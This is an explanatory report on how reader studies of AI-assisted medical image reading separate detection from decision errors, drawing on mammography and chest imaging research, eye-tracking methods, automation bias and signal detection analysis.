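# Separating detection from decision in reader studies of AI-assisted medical image reading

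## What a reader study measures and where a finding can be lost

In a reader study, several clinicians, called readers, interpret the same set of medical images from patients whose disease status the researchers already know. Manufacturers and regulators use these studies to find out whether artificial intelligence (AI) software helps readers. The readers interpret the images without the software (unaided reading) and with it (aided reading), and the researchers compare both sets of answers with the patients' known disease status.

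A reader study usually reports a few counts of right and wrong answers, which do not show how a wrong answer came about. A radiologist who fails to report a breast cancer may never have looked at that part of the image, may have looked without registering anything, or may have noticed the cancer and judged it harmless. Software that prevents one of these failures can be useless against another. The same problem arises when the software produces a written summary of a patient's record instead of a mark on an image.

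### Building the study

Researchers begin a reader study by choosing the cases. Cancer is rare in ordinary breast screening. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, puts the rate at three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. At that rate, every reader would have to read at least 25,000 mammograms to see 100 cancers, so researchers enrich the set with diseased cases. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, drew the mammograms of 379 women with cancer and 379 healthy women from the archive of a Swedish screening programme. Some teams also add hard cases. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, 130 of the 250 brain scans showed strokes so small that the researchers expected readers to have trouble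 seeing them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts both practices, but it warns in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance for makers of software that marks suspicious areas, that a set full of difficult images will exaggerate the software's benefit if the software helps most on those images.

Each case then needs a reference standard, the study's best account of the truth. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues linked every mammogram to a regional cancer registry and counted a woman as having cancer if she was diagnosed within two years of screening. Under this rule, a cancer that was not visible on the mammogram still counts as a miss. A diagnosis also doesn't show where the cancer was on the image, so some teams add its location. For *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, two radiologists outlined each lesion together, with help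 from MRI and pathology. Without such outlines, a reader who recalls a woman with cancer because of a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast gets credit for finding the cancer.

In the standard design, every reader reads every case, which gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. FDA wants the readers to resemble the product's eventual users and not to include the clinicians who set the reference standard.

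Two proportions summarise the answers:

- Sensitivity = diseased patients called positive ÷ all diseased patients
- Specificity = healthy patients called negative ÷ all healthy patients

Without AI, the readers in the Swedish study recalled (called back for further tests) 307 of the 379 women with cancer, a sensitivity of 81%. They did not recall 255 of the 379 healthy women, a specificity of 67%. With AI, sensitivity fell to 75% and specificity rose to 86%. Whether that is better or worse depends on how harmful a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm.

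The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve gets around the trade-off. Readers rate how suspicious each case is, and the researchers plot sensitivity against one minus specificity for every possible cut-off on the rating scale. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If readers change only their criterion (how much suspicion they require before reporting a finding), they move along the same curve and the area does not change. The FDA recommends asking for the clinical yes-or-no decision first and the rating immediately afterwards, because a cut-off that a statistician picks from the ratings may differ from the one the reader would have used in practice.

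None of these figures applies directly to the clinic. When radiologists at the Swedish hospital originally read the same 758 mammograms in routine screening, their sensitivity was 61% and their specificity 98%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study readers gradually noticed how many cancers the set contained and became quicker to flag a mammogram as suspicious. That is plausible, but the groups also differed in other ways. The original radiologists knew about earlier biopsies and reported symptoms, which the study readers did not, and their decisions affected the women's care. A reader study can support a comparison only between its own unaided and aided readings.

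### One cancer, from image to recall

Before reporting a small mass in a breast image, a reader must look at it, recognise it as something to consider, and decide that it is suspicious enough to report. In this report, detection covers the first two steps and decision is the third. Researchers who track eye movements classify missed findings as search, recognition or decision errors, according to which step failed.

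Reporting the finding does not yet bring the woman back. In the Swedish programme two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either flags it, two radiologists discuss the case and choose between a recall and a letter saying that she is healthy. That choice is the action, and cancers can drop out here as well. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues counted cases before and after the discussion:

| | Cancers flagged | Cancers recalled | Healthy women flagged | Healthy women recalled |
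|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 241 | 232 | 17 | 6 |
| Study readers without AI | 318 | 307 | 126 | 124 |
| Study readers with AI | 295 | 284 | 57 | 53 |

In routine screening, discussion worked reasonably well, removing 11 of 17 false alarms but losing nine cancers. The study readers' discussion without AI lost 11 cancers and removed only two of 126 false alarms. At least one reader had flagged each of those 11 mammograms, so a study that recorded only the final recall decision would have counted them with the cancers that nobody flagged. Neither reader flagged the other 61 cancers, and we can't tell from the counts whether the readers overlooked them or saw them and decided not to flag them.

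Screening programmes use "detection" differently. Their cancer detection rate is the number of confirmed cancers per 1,000 people screened, so it measures the result of the whole screening process. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without in MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. This is strong evidence that the AI-supported programme found more cancers, but the extra 1.4 per 1,000 could have come from readers looking in more of the right places, from readers reporting findings they would otherwise have dismissed, or from a change in who was recalled after a first reading.

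### Two readers with the same score

An invented example shows why this matters. Readers A and B each read 100 mammograms with cancer and 100 without. Both recall 80 of the cancers and 10 of the healthy women, so both have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Their misses have different causes:

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers recalled | 80 | 80 |
| Missed, never looked at | 15 | 5 |
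| Missed, seen and dismissed | 5 | 15 |

Suppose that software correctly marks every cancer, and that each reader judges newly noticed cancers as well as the ones they noticed unaided. Reader A reported 80 of the 85 cancers she saw. At that rate, she would report about 14 of the 15 she had missed, raising her sensitivity to 94%. Reader B reported 80 of the 95 he saw. He would report about four of the five he had missed, raising his sensitivity to 84%. The marks would not help him with the 15 cancers he had seen but dismissed, because he already knew their locations.

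The 94% is probably too high, since cancers that readers never notice are likely to be fainter than average. The gap between the readers would remain with a lower figure. A trial that happened to recruit readers like A would show a large benefit from the software, and one that recruited readers like B would show almost none, although the software and the unaided scores were identical.

A mark shows the reader where to look, but it also shows that the software rated the spot as suspicious. Reader B might change his mind about some of the 15 for that reason. The marks would then have altered his judgement and not his search, but the rise in sensitivity would look the same.

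### What the software shows, and when

US regulators define the two kinds of help separately. The FDA guidance covers products that direct attention to parts of an image that may contain an abnormality. Another rule, *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), covers software that helps to characterise lesions as suspicious for cancer, while the clinical user makes the diagnostic and management decisions. This software typically produces a malignancy score, which is relevant to Reader B's problem.

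Software can also assess the case as a whole. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested a system that left the mammogram unmarked and displayed a message beside it saying that a cancer might be present. A reader who sees such a message may search longer or accept weaker evidence of cancer, but still has to locate any cancer unaided.

Commercial products combine these forms. The system in the Swedish study, Lunit's Insight MMG, scored findings from 0 to 100 and coloured the location of any that scored 10 or more. It also printed the highest score for each breast below the images and classed the whole examination as positive or negative at a threshold of 40. A change in recalls with this system could come from any of these outputs, and the study was not designed to separate their effects.

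When the output appears matters as much as its form. Early mammography software worked as a second reader. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (Nover, Jagtap and colleagues, 2009) describes an FDA requirement that radiologists interpret a digital mammogram before seeing any marks. It also cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks they then saw. In concurrent reading, the output is available from the start. According to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from a European radiology society, several studies of chest scans found concurrent reading faster than second reading, often with slightly poorer performance. A few experiments reverse the order of second reading. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the nine readers had to inspect the AI's marks before the original images.

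Software can also show its marks only when the reader asks for them. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, one group of participants saw the marks automatically and missed 26% of cancers, while another group could choose whether to call them up and missed 32%. The false alarm rate was higher with automatic marks, at 30% compared with 17%.

The timing of the AI output determines which answers a researcher can compare. A second-reader study records the reader's unaided answer just before the AI output appears, on the same case and the same day. FDA sees two risks in this design. Readers get extra time with each image, which may help them regardless of the software, and they may be careless in the first reading if they know a second is coming. To discourage this carelessness, FDA suggests in its guidance that studies omit the aided reading for a random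 subset of cases and reveal which ones only after the reader has given the unaided answer.

Concurrent reading needs two sessions, at least four weeks apart so that memories of the images fade. In a crossover design, each reader reads half of the cases with AI in the first session and the other half with AI in the second, so that effects of the session cancel out. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues left six weeks between sessions but always ran the unaided one first. Anything their readers learned about the case set in the first session could affect their aided readings in the second, and the study cannot separate that learning from the effect of the AI.

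### Automation bias

Readers sometimes follow software when they should not. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) defines the term as the tendency to over-rely on automation. A narrower definition, which is easier to test, is following an automated suggestion, or treating the absence of one as an all-clear, when the available evidence contradicts it. Automation bias produces omission errors, in which the reader misses what the AI did not flag, and commission errors, in which the reader accepts an incorrect AI suggestion.

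An experiment outside imaging shows how to measure both. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students to prescribe listed medicines for a series of patients. Each list contained one dangerous item. The students missed it in 49% of scenarios without alerts, and in 78% when the software raised alerts but none for that item. They withheld a safe medicine in 64% of scenarios when a false alert flagged it, and in 7% without alerts. They had a drug reference, and the researchers had told them to check it.

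Nearly half of the dangerous items got through without any software involved, so only the increase of 29 percentage points over that baseline can count as automation bias. Likewise in image reading, when the AI and the reader both miss a cancer, the reader might have missed it without the AI.

An omission error can arise at any stage of reading. The reader may skip a region because the software did not mark it, look too briefly to notice the cancer, or see the cancer but dismiss it because it was unmarked. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept the machine's guidance and stop searching for confirmation, an effect reportedly strongest when the machine calls a case normal. Many omission errors would then occur at the looking stage, but the claim is about clinical decision support in general and is not based on records of where clinicians looked.

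Commission errors seem to be decision errors, since a false mark draws the reader's eyes to its location, but a reader can accept a mark without examining what lies under it. Lyell and colleagues cite studies that tied commission errors to reduced checking, and others in which people viewed all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice. Readers can also reject sound advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a paper by radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion.

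The Swedish readers recalled 39 women with cancer in the unaided session and then failed to recall them with AI. They recalled another 16 only with AI. Some of the 39 misses were probably omission errors, but readers also contradict themselves to some extent when they read the same mammograms twice without AI, and the study had no second unaided session to show how often. It also did not record whether the readers looked at those 39 cancers in the AI session and changed their minds, or did not look at them at all.

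## Sorting missed findings by where the reader looked

The Swedish researchers could have used an eye tracker to find out whether their readers looked at the 39 cancers those readers recalled only without AI. Since the 1970s, researchers have used eye tracking to separate search and recognition errors, in which the reader did not detect the finding, from decision errors. The tracker records only where the eyes point and for how long, so researchers have to infer what the reader noticed.

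### From eye movements to error types

People inspect an image by making three or four short stops a second, called fixations, with fast jumps between them. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019), most eye trackers shine infrared light at the eye, film the reflection from the cornea and work out the direction of gaze from the position of that reflection relative to the centre of the pupil.

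Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *What do experts look at and what do experts find when reading mammograms?*, applied the method to readers who were searching for breast masses. They went through four steps:

1. Calibrate the tracker. The reader looks at nine points on the screen, so that the software can convert eye positions into screen positions.
2. Draw a region around each mass. Wolfe and colleagues used either a box around the mass or a circle with a radius of 1.5 degrees of visual angle, whichever was more generous. At their viewing distance of 50 cm, 1.5 degrees is about 1.3 cm on the screen.
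3. Add up the time that the reader's eyes spent inside the region over the whole reading. This total is the dwell time.
4. Apply a cut-off, in this case 480 milliseconds (ms), to every mass that the reader missed.

A miss with no fixation in the region is a search error. If the reader did fixate the region, the miss is a recognition error when the dwell time is below the cut-off and a decision error when it is above. For example, if a reader fixates a mass for 200 ms, looks elsewhere, and comes back twice for 150 and 200 ms, the total dwell time is 550 ms, so the miss is a decision error.

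Measurement problems begin at the first step. Wolfe and colleagues recruited 24 readers but excluded seven because their recordings were poor or incomplete. Even good recordings are slightly inaccurate. The head-mounted tracker in *Modeling sequential context effects in diagnostic interpretation of screening mammograms* was accurate to within 0.5 degrees, a third of the radius that Wolfe and colleagues used. An error of that size can move a fixation near the edge of the region defined by that radius into or out of it.

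The three categories come from Kundel, Nodine and Carmody, who in 1978 tracked clinicians' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that can be early cancers. They reasoned that if a reader looked at a nodule for a long time, it must have seemed worth attention, even if the reader then made the wrong call. In *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, Wu and Wolfe (2019) report that the errors in that study were about 30% search, 25% recognition and 45% decision. Researchers still use these categories, including to compare reading with and without AI, as in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography*.

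Later authors disagree about the cut-off used in the original work. Wolfe and colleagues give 480 ms, Brunyé and colleagues give 600 ms, and Williams and Drew (2019), in *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, give one second.

### How the split varies

According to Wolfe, researchers traditionally thought that the three errors were about equally common in images of bone, breast and lung. That belief was based on small numbers of misses. In 1996 Krupinski reported 25% search, 25% recognition and 50% decision errors for experts reading mammograms, but her three experts missed only eight cancers in total, so these percentages represent two, two and four misses. With so few misses, the true share of decision errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 78%. Her novices made proportionally more recognition errors (42%) and fewer decision errors (29%).

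Wolfe and colleagues had far more misses to analyze. Their 17 remaining readers, including six breast specialists and seven trainees, each viewed 80 mammograms, 60 of which contained a mass. The readers clicked on the mass or pressed a button to call the image normal. They found only about 60% of the masses, which left roughly 400 misses.

The paper's summary reports the same 25-25-50 split that Krupinski found, but that split holds only for misses in which the reader called the image normal. In the other misses, the reader clicked on a harmless spot, which ended the trial. Of those misses, 40% were search errors and 31% were decision errors. The split for all misses was 34-27-39. The study design probably caused the extra search errors, since a click in the wrong place stopped readers who might have looked at the mass a few seconds later.

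Wolfe and colleagues also estimated how much of each image the readers had looked at. Readers covered about as much of an image when they wrongly called it normal as when they correctly did so, and those who never fixated the mass covered as much as those who did, so search errors did not seem to come from giving up early. Specialists and trainees performed about equally well, and accuracy depended more on the image than on the reader. These results may not carry over to screening, where cancers are rare, because three-quarters of the images in this study contained a mass and people tend to stop searching sooner when most images are normal.

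Two other studies found almost no search errors. In *Detection or decision errors?* (2004), Manning, Ethell and Donovan tracked the eye movements of four experienced radiologists reading 45 chest X-rays containing 33 nodules. The radiologists fixated every nodule they missed, for an average of 3.1 seconds, and 65% of the misses had a dwell time above the one-second cut-off. In *What eye tracking can tell us about how radiologists use automated breast ultrasound* (2022), Wolfe, Lyu and colleagues studied 12 readers using this technique, which produces stacks of images through the breast. There were only 20 misses to classify, of which 17 were decision errors, two were search errors and one was a recognition error.

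| Images | Study | Search | Recognition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Kundel and colleagues, 1978 | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Chest X-rays | Manning and colleagues | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Mammograms | Krupinski, experts only | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Mammograms | Wolfe and colleagues, all misses | 34% | 27% | 39% |
| Breast ultrasound | Wolfe and colleagues | 10% | 5% | 85% |

Decision errors are the largest group in every row, but other errors can be more common when readers scroll through a stack of slices. In their review of such images, Williams and Drew describe a study of lung computed tomography (CT) with relatively few decision errors. In virtual colonography, where the reader watches a simulated flight through the colon, most misses were recognition errors and search errors were rare. In breast tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of X-ray slices through the breast, most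 missed masses were recognition errors, while search and recognition errors were equally common for microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits).

Rubin and colleagues tracked the gaze of radiologists reading lung CT scans with 157 nodules in total. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade outlet, reports that the radiologists searched an average of only 26.7% of the lung tissue. One radiologist's gaze passed close to 100 of the nodules, and this reader reported 47 of them, missing 53 after looking at them and 57 without looking. Another radiologist's gaze passed close to 124 nodules, and this reader reported 103 of them, missing 21 after looking at them and 33 without looking. For both radiologists, more than half of all misses were search errors, meaning nodules the reader never looked at.

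Radiologists also differ in how they move through the stack. Some, known as drillers, keep their eyes on one part of the lung and scroll quickly through the slices. Others, known as scanners, look around each slice and scroll slowly. Search errors made up 60% of the scanners' misses and 30% of the drillers', according to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer detection*, a review of research on lung cancer reading. Software that marks nodules would presumably help scanners more than drillers.

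These percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of the misses, not error rates. Slices remove the overlap between structures that makes a flat X-ray ambiguous, so readers should misjudge fewer of the nodules they look at. If clearer images prevented 30 of the decision errors in 100 misses with Kundel's split of 30-25-45, the remaining 70 misses would split 43-36-21. Search errors would then be the largest group, even though readers made no more of them than before. Shares alone are not enough to distinguish this from a real increase in search errors.

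### Misses that follow a first finding

Many images contain more than one abnormality, and readers who have found one are more likely to miss the next. Radiologists have called this effect satisfaction of search since the 1960s, on the theory that a reader who has found something feels satisfied and stops looking. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, cite an estimate that the effect accounts for up to a third of certain radiological reading errors.

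Berbaum and colleagues developed the usual test. Readers interpret two versions of the same chest X-ray, one with only its original abnormality and one with a simulated nodule added. Because the images are otherwise identical, any drop in performance on the original abnormality must come from the nodule.

If readers stopped early, they would spend less time on images with two abnormalities, and the extra misses would be search errors. Berbaum and colleagues found no difference in time. Samuel and colleagues did find shorter searches, but they had capped each reading at 30 seconds, and their readers ran out of time on more than 80% of trials. In the same study, readers had fixated about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Most of the evidence therefore suggests that early stopping is not the main cause of the extra misses, at least in chest X-rays.

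Adamo and colleagues discuss two other explanations. Finding one target may prime the reader to look for similar ones, or the first target may use up attention and memory that the reader needs for the second. In laboratory experiments, people miss fewer second targets when both targets are identical, which supports the first explanation, and when the first target disappears from the screen once found, which supports the second. Neither explanation accounts for all the misses.

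The eye-tracking results for these misses are inconsistent. In one study of chest X-rays, Berbaum and colleagues found very few search errors, 35% recognition errors and 58% decision errors. Samuel and colleagues found mainly recognition errors, and in some abdominal examinations search errors dominated. Cain and colleagues asked people without medical training to find letter Ts among Ls and classified 38% of the misses as search errors. They put another 24% in a new category, in which people kept looking back at the first target, apparently to hold it in memory.

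A first finding can also change the reader's criterion. Adamo and colleagues separate studies in which the added nodule reduced only correct reports from studies in which it also reduced false alarms. Readers in the second group had become more reluctant to report anything. This pattern appeared mostly in later experiments with computed radiographs, and nobody has established why. An eye tracker would probably record the resulting misses as decision errors, but researchers would also need the false alarms to see that the criterion had moved.

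Computer marks on suspicious areas do not clearly reduce these misses. Berbaum and colleagues found as many with the marks as without them, although Adamo and colleagues cite another study with conflicting results.

### From gaze to thought

Studies may disagree partly because they sort misses by different dwell-time cut-offs. A miss with a dwell time of 550 ms counts as a decision error if the cut-off is 500 ms, but as a recognition error if it is 600 ms. Recognition is the last step of detection, so the cut-off determines how many misses count as failures of detection rather than decision.

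There is no agreed cut-off. Manning and colleagues cite 0.9 seconds as the minimum time a reader needs to detect a nodule, but Wolfe and colleagues describe work by Carmody and colleagues in which 300 ms was enough to detect 85% of nodules that people viewed directly. The right value probably also depends on the reader. Williams and Drew describe a study of chest X-rays in which experts spent less time on nodules than trainees did, and more of the experts' misses counted as recognition errors. The experts may really have failed to recognise more nodules, or they may have judged nodules faster, in which case a fixed cut-off would count some of their decision errors as recognition errors.

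In *Changes in Visual Attention Patterns for Detection Tasks due to Dependencies on Signal and Background Spatial Frequencies*, six observers viewed simulated breast images with inserted lesions and fixated the lesions fewer times in dense breasts than in less dense ones. If researchers use a single cut-off for all images, they could mistake a change in breast density for a change in the kind of mistake that readers make.

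A more serious problem is that people can look at something without registering it. Drew and colleagues placed a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of an average nodule, in a lung CT scan. Twenty of 24 radiologists failed to report it, although their eyes rested on it for an average of 329 ms. Wu and Wolfe class these misses as recognition errors. They are surely right, because no radiologist would notice a gorilla in a lung and decide that it was normal anatomy. But the sorting rule classifies these misses correctly only because the gaze was short. A reader could spend a full second on a region while studying a blood vessel beside the nodule, or pass over it five times for 200 ms each, without registering the nodule. Both misses would count as decision errors at every cut-off below one second.

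There is some evidence that readers can look at a nodule for a long time without being aware of it. A second article in Diagnostic Imaging describes a comparison of radiologists and medical students reading stacks of images. The students spent no more time looking at nodules they had not consciously detected than at healthy tissue. The researchers concluded that radiologists, unlike students, detect some nodules unconsciously. If so, something in the radiologists' visual system responds to the nodule and keeps their eyes on it, but they never consider whether to report it. Calling that a decision error uses the term loosely, and a second opinion on malignancy would not address the problem.

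Search errors raise the opposite difficulty, because people can detect things without fixating them. Kundel and Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for 200 ms, too briefly for an eye movement, and the radiologists still classified about 70% correctly. In a similar experiment with mammograms, radiologists could tell normal from abnormal images better than chance after 250 ms, but could not say where the abnormality was. A reader might therefore notice a spot in peripheral vision and dismiss it without looking at it directly. Eye tracking would then classify the miss as a search error, even though the reader detected the spot and decided against it.

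How much this matters depends on how much readers take in around the point of fixation. Kundel and colleagues found that readers were good at detecting nodules within 3.5 degrees of it, and Carmody and colleagues found that accuracy fell by half at 5 degrees. Using a larger region around the lesion reclassifies some search errors as recognition or decision errors, but it also includes a lot that readers don't process. In Wolfe and colleagues' study of mammogram readers, when a reader's eyes were only 2 degrees from a mass they had not yet fixated, the next eye movement went to the mass only about 30% of the time. Even on trials where the reader eventually found the mass, the chance of reaching it within three eye movements was only about 60%. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that many misses are failures of attention in places where the reader had already looked.

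Gaze does carry information about missed findings. In the study by Manning and colleagues, 80% of the correct decisions that an area was normal involved less than one second of gaze, whereas missed nodules received an average of 3.1 seconds. Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski had readers search chest X-rays for nodules, then circled every location that had held their gaze for more than a second and let them look again. Performance improved by 16%, and the readers found more nodules without raising more false alarms. A second look without circles made no difference.

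That experiment is good evidence that long gaze shows where missed nodules are, but weaker evidence that the readers had already recognised them. The circles may have led readers to reconsider spots they had rejected, or drawn their attention to nodules they had never been aware of. Wu and Wolfe add that feedback about gaze has been less useful in other settings.

The CT study by Rubin and colleagues partly addresses the objection about peripheral vision. Of the 992 nodules that radiologists correctly reported, 990 lay within 50 pixels of a point where the radiologist had looked. Readers of CT scans therefore almost never report a nodule without looking near it, which makes the search category more credible. The result doesn't show how often readers notice a nodule peripherally and dismiss it, because those nodules would not be among the 992.

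The method is more reliable for comparing two conditions than for estimating what fraction of misses were decision errors, because the same arbitrary cut-off applies to both conditions. Wu and Wolfe make this argument about estimates of how much of an image a reader has examined. The comparison becomes unreliable if one condition changes viewing time for reasons unrelated to recognition, as an AI mark does. A reader who would have looked at a lesion for 300 ms may look for 700 ms because of the mark, without recognising anything more, and the miss would then count as a decision error instead of a recognition error.

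Cain and colleagues estimated the cut-off from the distribution of dwell times in thousands of trials of their letter search, rather than fixing it in advance. Their estimate was about a quarter of the usual value in medical imaging. They also found little sign of two distinct kinds of error. Their data fitted a model in which evidence builds up while a person looks at an item, until there is enough to decide. On this view, recognition and decision errors lie on a continuum, and any cut-off between them is a convention. The participants were not radiologists and the letters were much simpler than a lung image, so the result may not apply to radiology. Testing it there would take far more readings than most eye-tracking studies collect.

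The other approach is to ask the readers. Berbaum and colleagues had radiologists describe their search aloud while reading chest X-rays, and counted a miss as a decision error only if the radiologist had consciously considered the abnormality. This gave a smaller share of decision errors and a larger share of recognition errors than the dwell-time rule. That rule had probably overstated how often these radiologists saw an abnormality and dismissed it. Talking also reduced the number of misses after a first finding, possibly because it made the radiologists search more deliberately. Their spoken accounts may therefore not describe how they read in silence.

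## Measuring detection and decision from marks, ratings and answers

Most reader studies record whether the reader recalled each patient, how suspicious the reader found the case, and sometimes where the reader marked the image, but not the reader's eye movements. These records contain some information about detection and decision, but extracting it requires assumptions about how readers reach their answers.

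### Separation and criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that every image gives the reader some amount of evidence for disease. In the simplest version, the evidence from healthy images follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evidence from diseased images follows the same curve, but with a higher mean, d′ ("d-prime"). The reader recalls the patient if the evidence exceeds a threshold, k.

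The hit rate, which is another name for sensitivity, is then Φ(d′ − k), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The false-alarm rate, which is one minus specificity, is Φ(−k). The function z reverses Φ, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Solving the two equations gives:

- d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The criterion c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, so c = k − d′/2. Readers lean towards recalling patients when c is negative and towards calling them healthy when it is positive.

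In the Swedish study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the readers without AI had a hit rate of 0.810 and a false-alarm rate of 0.327, with z-values of 0.88 and −0.45. That makes d′ = 0.88 + 0.45 = 1.33 and c = −½ (0.88 − 0.45) = −0.22. The same calculation for all three readings of these mammograms gives:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study readers without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.33 | −0.22 |
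| Study readers with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.75 | +0.20 |
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 2.43 | +0.93 |

At face value, the software helped the readers tell women with cancer from healthy women, but also made them less willing to recall women. The change in criterion alone would have lowered sensitivity to 68% and raised specificity to 81%, while the change in d′ alone would have raised sensitivity to 86% and specificity to 75%. The stricter criterion reduced recalls of women with cancer by more than the better separation increased them, so the readers recalled 23 fewer women with cancer. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women.

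The stricter criterion may well have come from the software. An earlier study had set the software's threshold at 40 to match the specificity of the average radiologist in ordinary screening, and the study readers were recalling far more healthy women than that radiologist would. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues describe two kinds of automation bias. In one, readers drift towards the software's balance of misses and false alarms, which is a change in c. In the other, they make more mistakes of every sort, which is a fall in d′. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the first kind could be useful, because it would make radiologists more consistent with one another. It's debatable whether a change in c should count as automation bias, since a reader can adopt a stricter criterion without going against the evidence.

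The individual readings also suggest a change in criterion. With AI, 66 first readings and 102 second readings changed from positive to negative, while only two first readings and four second readings changed the other way. Ordinary inconsistency would not produce this imbalance. Nearly all of the changes to negative involved mammograms that the reader had rated 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion, and about two-thirds of those changes were correct. These readers had noticed something in the first session and were unsure about it. The average time for the two readings of a mammogram fell from 21 to 13 seconds with AI, so they may also have searched less.

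The same counts show that the software helped readers find few new cancers. Readers recalled 16 women with cancer when they had AI but not when they read without it. If only six readings changed from negative to positive, then at most six of the 16 came from the 61 cancers that nobody had flagged without AI, and at least ten came from the 11 that a reader had flagged without AI but that were dismissed in discussion.

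### Why d′ is not detection

The invented readers A and B had identical scores, so both have a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22, although A mostly overlooked cancers and B mostly dismissed them. Despite its name, signal detection theory does not isolate detection. A reader's d′ falls when they never look at a cancer, which then gives them no more evidence than a healthy image would, and also when they examine a cancer carefully but cannot tell it from a cyst.

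The criterion, c, reflects only part of the decision, because a reader deciding about a visible mass needs to know what cancer looks like, and that knowledge affects d′. The value of c can also change when the reader's threshold does not, because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which moves with d′. If the Swedish readers had kept their unaided false-alarm rate of 33% while d′ rose to 1.75, c would have fallen from −0.22 to −0.43, even though they would have required as much evidence as before.

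Another problem is the assumption that the two bell curves are equally wide. Dev Chakraborty, a medical physicist, notes in *Chapter 6 The radiological search model (RSM)* of his online textbook that ratings of diseased cases usually vary more than ratings of healthy ones. One reason is that diseased cases are a mixture of those where readers find the cancer and those where they find only harmless spots, as they would in a healthy case.

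If the curves have different widths, d′ calculated from a single pair of rates changes whenever the reader's criterion does. For the Swedish result, suppose that the evidence from women with cancer varied nearly three times as much as the evidence from healthy women. A single ROC curve would then pass through both the original screening result and the unaided study result. At the specificity that readers reached with AI, that curve gives a sensitivity of 74%, and the readers with AI reached 75%. The software could therefore have changed only the readers' criterion, without improving their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue.

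Such a wide spread is possible here, because some of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram while others were obvious. But the original radiologists knew more about the women, so their result may not belong on the same curve as the study readers' results. If the extra information made the original radiologists more accurate, the study readers' true curve lies lower at that end, and the software did improve the study readers' accuracy. The readers' five-point ratings could help settle this, because each step on the scale gives another point on the curve.

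Ratings are less useful for obvious cancers that the reader overlooked. *Experimental system for measurement of radiologists' performance by visual search task*, which describes a test of overlooking errors, notes that confidence ratings work best when the decision is of borderline difficulty. A reader who overlooks an obvious cancer gives the image a low rating, as does a reader who examines a faint cancer and finds nothing suspicious. The rating doesn't show that the first reader would have been certain of cancer after looking at it once.

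### Scoring where the mark is

In a localisation ROC (LROC) study, the reader rates each image and marks its most suspicious location. A positive answer on a diseased image counts as a hit only if the mark is on the lesion, so readers get no credit for mistaking something else for the lesion. *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* uses LROC analysis when observers have to search the image, and ordinary ROC analysis when they know where the lesion would be.

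LROC allows only one mark per image, so it does not suit scans with several lesions. In a free-response (FROC) study, readers mark any number of suspicious locations, including none, and give each mark a confidence score (*A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices*, 2025). Researchers then plot the fraction of lesions marked against the average number of false marks per image at each confidence cut-off.

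Researchers cannot calculate d′ in the usual way when readers mark images freely. *Free-response operator characteristic models for visual search* (2007) explains that a person searching an image does not answer a fixed number of yes-or-no questions, so researchers have no total to divide the false alarms by. They can only count false marks per image, and that number has no upper limit.

The average also doesn't show how the false marks are spread across images. If one reader places a total of 20 false marks on five of 100 healthy images and another places one on each of 20 images, both average 0.2 per image. The first reader would call back five healthy people and the second 20. Instead of the average, the alternative FROC (AFROC) curve uses the fraction of healthy images with at least one false mark.

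Researchers who collect both detection and decision data can use these methods to score the two separately. *Extracolonic Findings*, a study of abnormalities outside the colon on low-dose CT scans, used one analysis for detecting findings and another for classifying them. Very few cases counted as normal in the detection analysis, so the researchers had to include false marks from all cases, whereas the classification analysis used only false marks from normal cases.

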